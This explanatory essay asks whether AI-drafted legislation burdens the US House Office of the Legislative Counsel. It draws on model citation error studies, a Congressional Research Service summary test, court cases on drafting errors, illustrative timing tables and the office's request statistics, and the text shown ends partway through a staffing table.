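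Some fairly recent models have done worse at citing court decisions. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. The share of case citations that were false fell from about 25% for the early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for an August 2024 release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Error rates for statutes may differ, and GPT-5.1 is now well behind the leading models, but a congressional aide might have used it as recently as last winter.

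None of these tests asked a model to draft an American bill. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) describes commercial models as limited at drafting law, but it relies on GPT-4-era evidence. Daniel Schuman's judgment that AI is "not capable" of drafting legislation worth enacting may still be right, but the old record of invented citations is not enough to support it. Which models House aides use also matters, but Politico's sources named only Claude and ChatGPT, products that have each included both strong and weak models.

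### What the current text would cure

If the aide gives the chatbot HOLC's Statute Compilation of the Small Harbors Act, the model can copy section 5 instead of relying on memory. This should prevent most misquotations, as well as instructions based on superseded wording if the copy is up to date. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) points out that an answer can quote a provision correctly and still be wrong because a later document had already replaced that provision.

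The Thai researchers measured how reading the wrong version of a law affects a model's answers. They gave 13 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) the correct sections for each case, using today's text in some runs and the text in force when the court ruled in others. In one case, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a social security payment. The law at the time did not list siblings as heirs, but a later amendment added them, so a model that read today's text wrongly awarded the sister the money.

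Reading the wrong version lowered the score by an average of 0.45 points out of 10 where an amendment had changed the rule, but did not lower it where the amendment had changed only the wording. In drafting, however, even a wording change that makes no difference to a judge is enough to make an instruction to strike the old words fail.

A model can be given the right text and still copy or cite it incorrectly. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), a test of legal citation style, supplied models with the material they needed for each citation. When Claude Opus 5 got a citation wrong, its answer was on average 21.1 single-character edits away from the correct one, far more than a missing comma.

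AI tools can also misread statutes. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested research tools that retrieve statutes before answering, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance laws. The answer key came from a survey that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend six months compiling. Westlaw's AI tool got 58% right and Lexis+ AI got 64%. STARA, a specialized tool that some of the same researchers had helped to build, got 83%. The tools confused related legal concepts and misread exceptions. For example, Westlaw's tool wrongly answered that Alaska could recover overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits, and it cited unrelated sections.

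The Labor Department's lawyers also made mistakes. STARA found self-employment programs in five states that the survey had missed, and STARA's accuracy rose to 92% after the researchers corrected the answer key for such omissions. Human review is therefore an imperfect standard for judging a chatbot, even when a team spends six months on it.

Giving an AI model the current text of the law would only partly help with definitions. A model that has the whole Small Harbors Act can detect that the act already defines "State" as the 50 states. Software may eventually catch contradictions between provisions. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) proposes having AI translate tax law into formal logic so that a program could flag inconsistencies to legislative counsel during drafting. But neither the act nor a logic program would show whether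 the member wants Puerto Rico and tribal nations to get harbor money.

Better statutory text helps least with the choice between a credit and a grant for the ferry commuters, because that choice depends on what the member wants, which isn't in any statute. In the German study, giving models the full text of the provisions cited in the expert's solution raised their legal essay scores by only 2 to 6 points out of 100.

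### The Congressional Research Service's 3%

The best-known official test of AI on bills comes from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which writes the bill summaries on Congress.gov and has a large backlog of them. In June 2026 its director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration that CRS had tried six language models over two years and that less than 3% of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity.

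Reports differ on the size of the test. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) gives about 1,000 bills, while Legis1, a congressional information service, gives 3,000 AI-generated summaries. Both can be right if several models summarized the same bills, producing an average of three summaries per bill. In that case, fewer than 90 of the 3,000 summaries would have passed.

The models were probably old by the time Donfried spoke. Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (March 2024) reported that CRS was developing five models to summarize bills. If the two-year test grew out of that project, it would have begun with early-2024 models, which predate all the top-ranked models in the Thai and German studies. Neither report of the hearing names the six models tested or breaks down the pass rate by model or date, so the 3% figure could hide a large improvement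 between the first model and the last. CRS plans to spend fiscal 2027 comparing ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Copilot.

CRS also sets a very high standard. Wilson (2026), in testimony to the House subcommittee that funds the legislative branch, recalled the acting Librarian of Congress saying that CRS "cannot afford a single hallucination". A summary with one misleading sentence would fail that standard even if an analyst could fix it in a minute. The reports give no figure for how many first drafts by human analysts would pass unedited. Donfried told the Committee on House Administration that, after the test, CRS looked for smaller jobs within the process that AI could do, such as identifying which bills are headed for the floor so that analysts can start with those.

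The test does not measure drafting. A summary is easier in one respect, because the writer only has to explain an existing bill, while a drafter has to decide what the bill should do and fit it into other laws. But a summary can fail for being unbalanced or for dwelling on the wrong section, which would not matter in the same way for a draft amendment. Someone could also check mechanically whether the instructions in a draft amendment match the statute, and no such check exists for a summary's relevance. A model might therefore fail CRS's standards for summaries and still write a usable amendment, or meet them and still choose the wrong tax break when drafting.

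### How a wrong word becomes a lawsuit

If HOLC misses a mistake and Congress enacts the bill, nothing may happen for a while, because a court will not rule on a statute merely because someone has noticed a fault in it. An agency first has to apply the law in a way that injures someone enough for them to sue, as when a town loses a grant or a company pays more tax. Two appeals courts may then read the same words differently, so that the law varies by region until the Supreme Court or Congress resolves the disagreement.

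One of these cases arose from the quotation marks in a 1916 act of Congress. The act amended several older laws at once and let national banks in towns of up to 5,000 people sell insurance. Its quotation marks made the insurance provision look like part of a section on bank debts. In 1918 Congress replaced that section and did not repeat the insurance provision. From 1952 the editors of the U.S. Code left the provision out, with a note that Congress had repealed it.

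Banks kept relying on the provision anyway. Decades later, a federal regulator allowed a bank to sell insurance to customers everywhere from a branch in Banks, Oregon, population 489, and insurance agents sued. Neither side argued that the provision had been repealed, but the appeals court raised the question itself and held that it had. In *United States National Bank of Oregon v. Independent Insurance Agents of America* (1993), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The subject and structure of the 1916 act showed that somebody had put the quotation marks in the wrong place and that the insurance provision belonged elsewhere. The provision was therefore still law 75 years after its supposed repeal.

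Eleven years later the Court declined to repair a statute. The bankruptcy code had allowed courts to pay several kinds of professionals from a bankrupt debtor's estate, in a list that ended with "or to the debtor's attorney". A 1994 rewrite dropped those words. The deletion looked accidental because the remaining list lacked the "or" it needed, and the next part of the sentence still included the word "attorney", which no longer matched anyone on the list.

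In *Lamie v. United States Trustee* (2004), a debtor's attorney asked the Court to treat the omission as a mistake and pay him. The Court refused because the sentence, though awkward, could be applied as written. A debtor's attorney was on the list only if the bankruptcy trustee had hired him. The Court held that if Congress had meant something else, it should amend the statute. Congress amended the same sentence in 2005 but did not put debtors' attorneys back.

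*King v. Burwell* (2015) involved far more money. The Affordable Care Act gave tax credits to people who bought health insurance through "an Exchange established by the State". The act defined "State" as the 50 states and the District of Columbia, which left out the federal government, and the federal government ran the exchange in 34 states. Four people in Virginia argued that nobody could get credits through a federal exchange. They disputed that the phrase was a drafting error, saying that Congress meant it to pressure states into setting up exchanges.

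The Court upheld the credits, 6 to 3. Chief Justice Roberts found the phrase ambiguous when read with the rest of the act, because other provisions implied that federal exchanges would have customers eligible for credits. He also reasoned that the challengers' reading could have wrecked the insurance markets the act was meant to improve. Roberts remarked on the act's "inartful drafting", noting that it contained three sections numbered 1563. Justice Scalia objected in dissent that the majority had rewritten plain words.

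### Repair or enforce

Courts will usually correct a drafting slip, such as misplaced punctuation or a wrong cross-reference, when the text plainly cannot be meant literally and only one correction is plausible. But they normally enforce a text that works as written, even if the result is harsh. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), a family lost its mining claims because the law required an annual filing "prior to December 31" and the family filed on December 31. Congress had very likely meant the end of the year, but the Supreme Court enforced the deadline as written.

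Judges also disagree about which drafting mistakes courts can correct. The Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 required people who wanted to appeal certain orders to apply "not less than 7 days" after the order. Read literally, this makes them wait a week and sets no deadline. Several appeals courts read "less" as "more", but the Seventh Circuit refused to in 2008. Congress corrected the statute the next year.

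If an AI-drafted bill contained the instruction to strike "shall not pay more than $500,000", a court might well carry it out, because the change Congress wanted is obvious. The court would probably enforce a definition of "State" that covers only the 50 states, and almost certainly a deduction where the member had wanted a credit, because both work as written. Hurried readers are also least likely to notice mistakes like these two.

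Chatbots could also cause trouble by using different terms for the same thing. Courts generally assume that Congress chose its words carefully, and therefore that different terms in one statute mean different things. Suppose a chatbot writes "ferry landing" in section 2 and "ferry terminal" in section 3. A company that owns a terminal with no landing could then argue that section 2 does not apply to it, and it makes no difference in court that no person intended the distinction.

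A drafting mistake can be expensive even without a lawsuit. The 2017 tax law let businesses deduct the full cost of many investments at once, and Congress meant this to include renovations inside shops and restaurants. But when it merged three older categories of renovation into one, it forgot to give the new category the 15-year write-off period needed to qualify. The renovations fell into the default category for commercial buildings and had to be written off over 39 years.

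This became known as the "retail glitch". A shop that spent $390,000 on a refit could deduct only about $10,000 a year instead of the whole sum in the first year. At the 21% corporate tax rate, that cut its first-year tax saving from $81,900 to about $2,100. The shop would get the rest of the saving over the next four decades, but it had to pay its contractor that year. Although the conference report showed what Congress had intended, the IRS had to apply the statute as written. In March 2020, 27 months after the mistake became law, Congress added the missing words retroactively in the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law.

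### Whether *Loper Bright* raises the stakes

Under *Chevron* (1984), when a statute was unclear, a court had to accept a reasonable reading by the agency in charge of it, even if the judge preferred another. Agencies could therefore settle many ambiguities before they became a problem for Congress. *Loper Bright* (2024) overruled *Chevron*, so judges now decide which reading is best, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive.

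The dispute began with a gap in a statute. A fisheries law let the government require observers on fishing boats but did not make clear who had to pay for them in the Atlantic herring fishery. The agency made the boat owners pay, at an estimated cost of up to $710 a day, and the owners sued.

For AI-drafted bills, the change matters most where the text is vague. If a bill pays for "a public ferry landing" without defining it, the Secretary could once have decided that a private dock open to the public qualified, and a court would probably have accepted that. Now a court will uphold that decision only if it agrees that this is the best reading of the law. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for instance by letting the Secretary define the term. But an aide who never considered the question won't notice that a chatbot's draft lacks such a sentence.

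*Loper Bright* matters much less when a statute's text is clear but wrong. Even under *Chevron*, agencies had to follow unambiguous statutes, so *Chevron* deference could not have helped the attorney in *Lamie* or the shops caught by the retail glitch. In *King v. Burwell*, the Court refused to defer to the IRS under *Chevron* because it thought the question was too important for Congress to have left to a tax agency. Stockwell (2026), who heads the advocacy arm of the Bipartisan Policy Center, argued in a letter to House appropriators that *Loper Bright* requires Congress to delegate authority more explicitly, and cited this as a reason to give HOLC more money. The point about delegation is sound, but the letter includes no estimate of how many more disputes will follow.

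A Supreme Court decision from the same summer, *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), may add to them. It held that the six-year limit for challenging a federal regulation starts when the regulation injures the plaintiff, not when the agency issues it. A company founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a regulation from 2027, and so contest the agency's reading of a badly drafted statute.

### No AI case yet

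Harm from AI-drafted text in Congress is still a prediction. Politico found that no bill voted on by either chamber had turned out to be entirely AI-crafted, and the coverage of its story mentions no lawsuit over a chatbot's mistake in a federal statute. That does not rule out a bill in which a chatbot wrote one definition and people wrote the rest. This has already happened in Arizona, where ChatGPT helped write the definition of a deepfake in the state's deepfake law.

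The lack of cases is weak evidence of how many mistakes are coming. The bankruptcy error took almost ten years to reach a Supreme Court decision and the misplaced quotation marks took 77, while chatbots that can write a plausible bill have existed for about four. Courts also don't ask who wrote the text, so a lawsuit over an AI error could reach judgment without anyone identifying the error as AI-made.

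## Why fixing a draft can take longer than writing one

The technology adviser who spoke to Politico said that AI drafts take up more of HOLC attorneys' time than they save, even though most of the words are already in place. Correcting a mistake may prevent a lawsuit, but the attorney has to spend time finding it and then fixing it. Nobody has published timings, so the best way to test the adviser's claim is to list what it assumes about attorneys' hours and check which assumptions hold.

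### Two sums

When an attorney writes a bill from scratch, the time adds up like this:

> Drafting = settling the policy + writing + checking

When the client supplies a text, the sum is different:

> Fixing = settling the policy + reading + checking + (faulty provisions × time to repair one)

"Reading" includes using words the client may not have chosen to work out what the client wanted. A repair includes rewriting the provision, checking the new version and explaining the change to the client. Settling the policy appears in both sums because the client has to decide in either case who gets the money and what happens if the recipients misspend it.

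Suppose the bill to repair ferry landings has 20 provisions. All the hours in this table are invented:

| Task | From scratch | Fixing a supplied draft |
|---|---|---|
| Settling the policy | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Reading the draft | none | 1 hour |
| Writing 20 provisions | 5 hours (15 minutes each) | none |
| Checking 20 provisions | 2 hours (6 minutes each) | 4 hours (12 minutes each) |
| Repairs | none | 24 minutes per faulty provision |
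| **Total** | **10 hours** | **8 hours, plus repairs** |

The supplied draft saves the attorney five hours of writing but adds three hours of reading and checking, a net saving of two hours before any repairs. Five repairs take two hours, so if more than five of the 20 provisions (25%) are faulty, fixing the draft takes longer than writing a new one. If half are faulty, fixing it takes 12 hours.

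That threshold depends heavily on the other numbers:

| Change to the example | Fixing time before repairs | Fixing takes longer if |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 hours | more than 25% of provisions are faulty |
| Checking takes 6 minutes per provision | 6 hours | more than 50% are faulty |
| Checking takes 18 minutes per provision | 10 hours | any provision is faulty |
| Settling the policy takes 2 hours | 7 hours | more than 37.5% are faulty |
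| Settling the policy takes 4 hours | 9 hours | more than 12.5% are faulty |
| The draft has 40 provisions where 20 would do | 13 hours | always |

In the last row, the attorney spends two hours reading and eight hours checking, so even a flawless draft takes longer than writing the bill from scratch. A chatbot can produce the extra 20 provisions in seconds, but the attorney cannot just cross them out, because the client may want some of them.

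A single wrong choice at the start can also make almost every provision in a draft faulty. If a chatbot writes a tax credit where the member wanted a grant, for example, the attorney may have to replace nearly the entire bill.

According to The Next Web, Burke testified in March 2026 that outside text, "human or computer", often takes significantly longer to review, presumably compared with text that HOLC's own attorneys wrote. In the example, that is the difference between 12 minutes and 6 minutes per provision, plus the time for repairs. Even if Burke is right, an attorney could still finish the ferry bill in nine hours instead of ten. The testimony therefore supports one of the assumptions behind the adviser's claim but not the claim itself.

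Whether fixing a draft takes longer than writing one also matters only for clients who want legal review. "Not all clients want full legal review," Burke told appropriators in April 2025, since legislative proposals serve various legitimate goals. If a member introduces a bill mainly to take a public position and asks HOLC only to format it, an attorney doesn't have to look for most of the mistakes.

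### Checking a stranger's text

An attorney who writes a cross-reference has the other statute open and knows why they are citing it, but a reviewer has to find that statute, read it and work out why somebody cited it. *Constituencies and Control in Statutory Drafting* (Oei and Osofsky, 2019) gives examples from the tax code of how much can depend on a few words.

Section 199A of the tax code gives a deduction to the owners of many unincorporated businesses but restricts it for high earners in certain service professions. It takes the list of professions from section 1202, with an instruction to ignore the words "engineering, architecture". If a chatbot reproduced the cross-reference but left out the instruction, the sentence would look normal, and high-earning engineers and architects would lose the deduction. The attorney could find the mistake only by reading section 1202 and asking whether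 the client meant to restrict the deduction for those professions.

A missing definition can be just as hard to judge. The tax code uses the term "trade or business" in several places without defining it. Courts have interpreted the term for decades and taxpayers rely on those interpretations, so a definition added by a chatbot could cause problems even if it looked like an improvement. One former official told Oei and Osofsky that drafters change long-standing wording only for an overriding reason: "You don't do it just to improve marginally." For the same reason, attorneys usually make the smallest edit that works. If a chatbot rewrites a whole section in clearer English to change one number, the attorney has to compare the two versions word by word to find out what else changed.

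Good prose arguably makes errors harder to find. When a constituent writes a bill, the headings are often wrong and the penalties vague, so the attorney knows from the first page to be careful. A trade association's draft may have a competent tax title and a careless section on enforcement, and the difference in quality helps the attorney decide where to look. A chatbot writes in the same fluent style whether the aide spent a week on the policy or typed one line, so the attorney has to check everything equally carefully.

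But nobody seems to have tested this on legislative attorneys, and a polished draft is quicker to read. HOLC's comparison software also catches a misquoted statute however well the rest of the bill reads. Good prose is more likely to hide a valid reference to the wrong section, or a policy choice that nobody made.

### What the client has decided

Engadget reported that, according to Politico's sources, staff who draft with AI do not have to learn the issue as deeply. If so, the attorney will spend longer settling the policy, because the aide will have to find answers to the attorney's questions. In the example, one extra hour of this halves the share of provisions that must be faulty before fixing a draft takes longer than writing one.

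The claim is plausible because House staff learn about bills mainly in joint drafting sessions with HOLC. Burke testified in 2025 that staff turnover and the volume of legislation made this teaching especially necessary. An aide who sends HOLC a finished text may think there is nothing left to discuss.

However, cause and effect could run the other way. The aides who knew least about an issue, or had the least time, may have been the most likely to ask a chatbot for a bill. They would have known little about the issue even if they had sent a two-line email instead. A chatbot can also help an aide prepare. An aide who asks it for the arguments against a grant program, or for a list of decisions the member needs to make, may come to HOLC with better answers than one who has only a lobbyist's memo.

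The history of tax drafting gives a better idea of how useful the conversation is. Professional drafting in the House began with tax. According to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, a fund at Columbia University offered the House an experiment in 1916, and Middleton Beaman, a Columbia law professor, helped the Ways and Means Committee draft several bills over the next two years. Ward Hussey joined the office in 1946 and stayed for 43 years, rising to lead it.

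In Hussey's time, a tax bill might start with a "conceptual markup". In an ordinary markup, a committee goes through a bill's text and amends it. In a conceptual one, members discussed what the law should do, with help from the Joint Committee on Taxation, whose nonpartisan staff includes tax lawyers, accountants and economists. Only after this discussion, according to TaxProf Blog, Hussey questioned the staff and wrote the statute with a deputy, John Buckley.

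This order makes it easy to change a concept. During a conceptual markup, a member who realized that a deduction would do little for deckhands could say so, and the staff would change a line in their notes. If the member realizes it after reading a 30-page draft, somebody has to rewrite most of the draft. The problem is also easier to notice in a plan to "help ferry commuters with a deduction" than in amendatory instructions to six sections of the tax code.

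According to TaxProf Blog, control of bill text spread beyond one or two dominant drafters after Ways and Means, under chair Bill Archer, gave up the purely conceptual markup in the mid-1990s. By that account, an aide who gets a bill from a chatbot is only extending a shift that Congress began 30 years ago.

The old system was not always orderly. Oei and Osofsky interviewed 26 current and former officials who had worked on tax legislation, one of whom described the committee's 26-day markup of what became the Tax Reform Act of 1986. There was no time to finish the policy before drafting the text, so drafters often wrote in the middle of the night. If they ran into a policy problem, the staff took it back to the committee, the Joint Committee on Taxation and the Treasury Department for guidance. Text and policy developed together, and the process still worked reasonably well, although Congress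 had to pass a long list of technical corrections in 1988.

Settling policy before writing text may matter less than whether the drafter can get an answer. The drafters in 1985 could take questions to the people with authority to decide them. An HOLC attorney with a chatbot's draft can email the aide, but the aide may not know that the text contains a decision. TaxProf Blog suggests that staff who used AI as one tool in a back-and-forth with experts, rather than as a substitute for that exchange, might recover some of what Hussey's sessions provided.

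These interviews have limits as evidence about HOLC. The office declined to take part, citing confidentiality, so the accounts of its attorneys come from people who worked alongside them. Some were recalling events from more than 30 years earlier. And most interviewees thought drafting choices, such as whether to write a rule or an exception, did not matter much, so they left them to the legislative counsel's offices. Some thought questioning those choices would be nitpicking. HOLC therefore has reason to worry about supplied text, since few other people in the process will examine the wording.

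### Throwing the draft away

An attorney could abandon a draft that would take longer to fix than to replace. In the example, an attorney who reads the draft for an hour, decides it is hopeless and writes the bill from scratch will spend 11 hours instead of ten. The adviser's claim would be true, but the loss would be only an hour. The loss can be large only if something stops attorneys from giving up on the draft early.

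An attorney may not realize early on that a draft is bad. One who checks half the provisions before giving up has spent three hours, which brings the total to 13. The better the draft looks, the longer the attorney is likely to take to see that it is bad.

The client may also care about the wording. Outside groups often read a bill more closely than the member does. One of Oei and Osofsky's interviewees said members pay little attention to statutory language until the people pushing for a bill complain that some phrase ruins it, and then tell staff to get it changed. Another said staff sometimes kept the text from members so it would not leak to lobbyists. If a supplied draft has already circulated among several trade associations, each may have a sentence it will defend. An attorney who replaces that sentence has to explain why and perhaps negotiate over the new one.

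This should be less of a problem with a chatbot's draft. If an aide generated it that morning, nobody has negotiated its wording, and the aide may be happy to have it replaced. But attorneys often do not know where a draft came from. The phrase "public ferry landing" could have come from two months of talks between ferry operators and port authorities, or from one prompt. Unless the client says which, a careful attorney has to treat the phrase as deliberate.

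Even a bad draft contains some information about what the client wants. If the client's email says only "please see attached", an attorney who discards the draft has to go back and ask what the bill is supposed to do. There may be no time for that if the bill has to be ready for a committee vote the next morning.

### People with stopwatches

The closest evidence on whether fixing a draft takes longer than writing one comes from software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* in July 2025. It recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large, mature software projects and had them list 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task.

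The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they thought it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent some of their time reading, testing and cleaning up the rest.

In some ways these developers resemble HOLC's attorneys. They were experts editing a large body of existing text whose unwritten conventions a newcomer would miss. They lost time even though they could discard anything the AI produced, or not use it at all. This weakens the argument that an attorney can always limit the time lost on an AI draft by starting again.

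The developers had chosen the tasks and written the prompts themselves, so they knew what they wanted. An HOLC attorney has to work that out from somebody else's draft, which should make the job slower. But an attorney who only receives the result avoids the hour a developer may waste trying one prompt after another.

METR's result is also old. In February 2026 it reported on a second experiment, begun in August 2025 with newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the real saving was probably larger, because many developers had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. Today's models are better still, so an argument about AI drafts that relied on the 19% figure would be out of date, although the finding that people misjudged their own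 speed may well still hold.

That finding is also a reason to be cautious about the account from Politico's adviser. The developers' estimates were off by about 39 percentage points, even though they had just done the work. As far as anyone outside HOLC knows, its attorneys have not timed themselves. An attorney may remember one terrible 60-page draft and forget five short ones that needed only a few corrections.

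The best-known evidence on cleaning up a colleague's AI-made work, which none of METR's developers had to do, is a survey by researchers at Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp. *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer et al., 2025) uses "workslop" for AI-made work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Of the 1,150 full-time US office workers surveyed, 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month. Those workers estimated that each instance took them almost two hours to deal with.

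HOLC is in the same position as these recipients, losing time while the sender saves it. But the survey is weak evidence of how much time HOLC loses. Respondents had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and were probably more likely to suspect it when the work was bad. They estimated the time from memory. They were also not asked how long the same work would have taken them to do themselves, which matters here because spending two hours fixing a draft still saves time if writing it would have taken ten.

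Trials in which law students used AI have mostly found large time savings. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), 60 law students did four tasks, including drafting a complaint and a contract, with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 finished 12% to 32% faster, depending on the task, and their work was on average about as good or slightly better. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025), a larger trial with 127 students, tested a newer OpenAI model, o1-preview, and a legal research tool called Vincent AI. Both saved time and improved the quality of the students' work on several tasks. But o1-preview also introduced more invented material. Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before answering, largely avoided this problem.

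These trials timed the students, whose role corresponds to the congressional aide's. Professors graded the work, but nobody recorded how long a practicing lawyer would have needed to get it ready for court. The students could therefore have saved a lot of time even if the next person to handle their work lost a lot. The results on quality are harder to reconcile with the complaints about AI drafts, because if people with AI produce work that is as good or better, the recipient should not have more to fix.

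This is probably because the students had legal training and a defined assignment, and had to put their own effort into the result. An aide who forwards a chatbot's first attempt has done none of the checking that the students did. If that is right, the attorney's workload depends more on who sends the AI draft than on the AI. HOLC could test this by giving attorneys pairs of similar requests, one with an AI draft and one with a short description of the policy, and timing both.

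### Harder drafts, or more of them

Burke's phrase "human or computer" suggests that AI text causes the same sort of trouble as any other outside text, which Congress has plenty of experience with. In *Legislating in the Shadows*, Walker (2017) describes how federal agencies draft the bills an administration wants and also give congressional staff confidential "technical drafting assistance" with their own bills. Walker points out that, in giving this assistance, agencies use their expertise to keep Congress from considering bills that would needlessly disrupt existing law.

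If section 4 of an agency's draft refers to an obscure definition, somebody at the agency knows why, and the member's aide can call them. A lobbyist who supplied a draft will usually return such a call within minutes, because they want the bill to pass. The aide can also ask a chatbot about its draft and get a reason, quite possibly a good one, but that reason is not evidence of what the member wanted when the aide requested the bill.

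Whether a chatbot's draft adds or saves time depends on what it replaces. It probably takes longer to review than a good agency draft, but it may well take less time than a bill that a constituent wrote at home, which might not say who has to do what. If an aide would otherwise have sent two lines describing the idea, the answer depends on how many faults the draft has, as in the ferry example.

The change in the number of drafts is easier to predict. Many half-formed ideas used to never become bill text because hiring a drafter was expensive. Gizmodo compares the situation to AI-written lawsuits, where more people feel able to produce precise legal documents that others then have to read. The technologist Ari Hershowitz described the effect as a factor of 100, but he meant this as a figure of speech, not an estimate.

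Charlotte Lee, who helped design HOLC's comparison tool, told Politico that "Members and interest groups get to write things with AI" while the office's attorneys cannot use commercial AI. She called this "a complete incongruency". While the attorneys can't use these tools, better chatbots will make drafts quicker to write, but not much quicker to check unless the drafts contain fewer mistakes.

More drafts could overload the office even if each one saved time. Suppose chatbots improve until only two of the ferry bill's 20 provisions are faulty. Fixing the draft then takes 8.8 hours, and ten such bills take 88 hours instead of 100. But if drafting becomes so easy that clients ask for 12 bills instead of ten, the attorneys spend almost 106 hours. They would then be right to say that AI had given them more work, even though the adviser would be wrong about each bill.

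## Whether the office has the capacity to absorb the extra work

HOLC has hired quickly since 2018, and by 2025 each attorney had fewer requests to handle than two years earlier. This is some evidence against the claim that AI-drafted bills are overwhelming the office, but it does not disprove it, because a request can take ten minutes or three weeks.

### What HOLC counts

A request is when a client asks for a bill, an amendment or a revision. A draft is a document an attorney writes in response, and one request may lead to several drafts. HOLC also reports how many of its drafts were bills and how many bills members later introduced. The number of requests comes closest to measuring demand. Introduced bills are public and easy to count, but they leave out most of the attorneys' work.

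Each Congress lasts two years, with one session a year. The table's figures for bill introductions, which exclude resolutions, come from Burke's April 2025 testimony, and those for drafts and attorneys come from Ballou's April 2024 testimony. The last row gives the number of drafts per attorney.

| | 115th (2017–18) | 116th (2019–20) | 117th (2021–22) | 118th (2023–24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced, both sessions | 7,401 | 9,067 | 9,709 | 10,564 |
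| Drafts prepared, first session | 24,524 | 26,931 | 29,821 | 33,321 |
| Attorneys, first session | 49 | 49 | 57 | 61 |
| Drafts per attorney, first session | 500 | 550 | 523 | 546 |

Drafts rose 36% over the period, but about three-fifths of that growth had happened by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Drafts per attorney peaked in 2019. So the House was already requesting many more drafts when chatbots arrived, and HOLC had roughly kept pace by hiring.

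Amendments also grew, from 14,682 in the 114th Congress to 21,484 in the 118th. Many come in bursts, as with the annual defense bill. In 2023, members filed more than 1,600 amendments to it at the Rules Committee, and Ballou warned that the legislative process could not sustain that level of effort. Members filed at least 1,387 the next year, and the committee's list for 2026 has 1,400 entries. The defense bill is an obvious place to look for a surge in amendments caused by chatbots, but these counts don't show one.

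These measures are not always consistent, so comparisons are safest within one series. Ballou reported an average of 58 "Member requests" in 2023, up from 33 in 2017. If that means 58 for each of the House's 441 members and delegates, the total for the year is more than 25,000. But HOLC later reported only 21,979 requests for a 13-month period that includes 2023, so the two figures must count either requests or members differently.

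### Three bills prepared for every one introduced

In the 118th Congress HOLC prepared 30,494 bills, and members introduced 10,564. Burke's testimony gives both numbers without explaining the gap of almost 20,000.

Much of it probably consists of bills that members asked for and then dropped. A member may want to see an idea in statutory language before deciding whether to pursue it, or may fail to find a cosponsor from the other party. Two offices may each request a bill on ferry landings and then agree to introduce only one. A committee may ask for two versions of a program and choose between them, or add a finished bill to a larger one as a new title.

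Revisions may account for some of the rest. Burke refers to "individual bills" and Ballou to "discrete drafts", which suggests that HOLC counts separate documents rather than every round of comments on the same one, but neither statement defines its term. If a substantially revised bill counts again, the ratio could mean that a typical bill goes through about three versions before a member introduces it.

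A member who reads a draft and drops a bad idea has made good use of the attorney's time, so the gap is not a measure of waste.

The number of bills introduced also depends on factors unrelated to drafting. The 118th Congress was the first since 1977 in which members introduced more than 10,000 House bills, and the 1977 total was high because limits on cosponsorship led members to introduce duplicates.

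### 72% or 5.7%

Politico illustrated the pressure on HOLC with a 72% rise in requests. Burke's most recent testimony, from March 2026, gives a rise of 5.7%, as The Next Web noticed. Both figures are correct, and both compare the current Congress, the 119th, with the one before it. They cover different periods:

| Requests received | 118th Congress | 119th Congress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 days | 3,271 | 5,623 | +72% |
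| The following 11 months | 18,708 | 17,616 | −6% |
| First 13 months in total | 21,979 | 23,239 | +5.7% |

The middle row was calculated by subtraction, which assumes that HOLC counted requests the same way in both statements. If it did, the whole increase came in January and February 2025, and over the next 11 months HOLC received slightly fewer requests than in the same months of the previous Congress.

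A rush at the start of a Congress is normal because bills that have not become law die when the old Congress ends, and members have to reintroduce them. It is less clear why the rush was so much bigger in 2025. The House went without a Speaker for the first days of the 118th Congress, which may have lowered the earlier count a little, but a few lost days cannot explain a 72% increase. Introductions in the first 60 days rose too, by 39%, so members were not just requesting drafts and leaving them unused.

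AI may have contributed to the 72% figure, since staff and trade associations could already use ChatGPT in early 2025. But the count ended about six months before Speaker Mike Johnson announced the House's Copilot deal in September, as FedScoop reported, so it does not measure the effect of the House's own rollout. HOLC's figures also do not separate requests that came with AI-drafted text from other requests.

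The later decline is also weak evidence that AI has had no effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) reports that Congress's own funding lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025. Many legislative branch activities shut down, though some legislative work continued. If requests halved during those six weeks, that alone would reduce the 11-month total by about 6%. A chatbot may also change what clients attach to their requests without changing how many requests they make.

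The more dramatic figure has stayed in use longer. The House Appropriations Committee's *Budget Hearing* (2026) notice lists Burke as a witness on March 17. Three days later, Stockwell wrote to the same subcommittee asking for more money for HOLC and said that requests "have skyrocketed". That was accurate for the first two months of the Congress but not for the first 13.

### More attorneys, most of them new

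HOLC had 47 attorneys in 2018 and 78 in the first session of the current Congress, an increase of two-thirds. Their average experience fell from 15.5 years in 2018 to 11.4 in 2024, then recovered to 12.1 by April 2025, partly because some former attorneys came back.

A falling average sounds like an office losing its experts. But hiring beginners lowers the average even if nobody leaves. HOLC also publishes the share of attorneys with less than ten years of service, and multiplying it out gives approximate headcounts:

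| | 2018 | April 2025 | First session of the 119th Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 47 | 73 | 78 |
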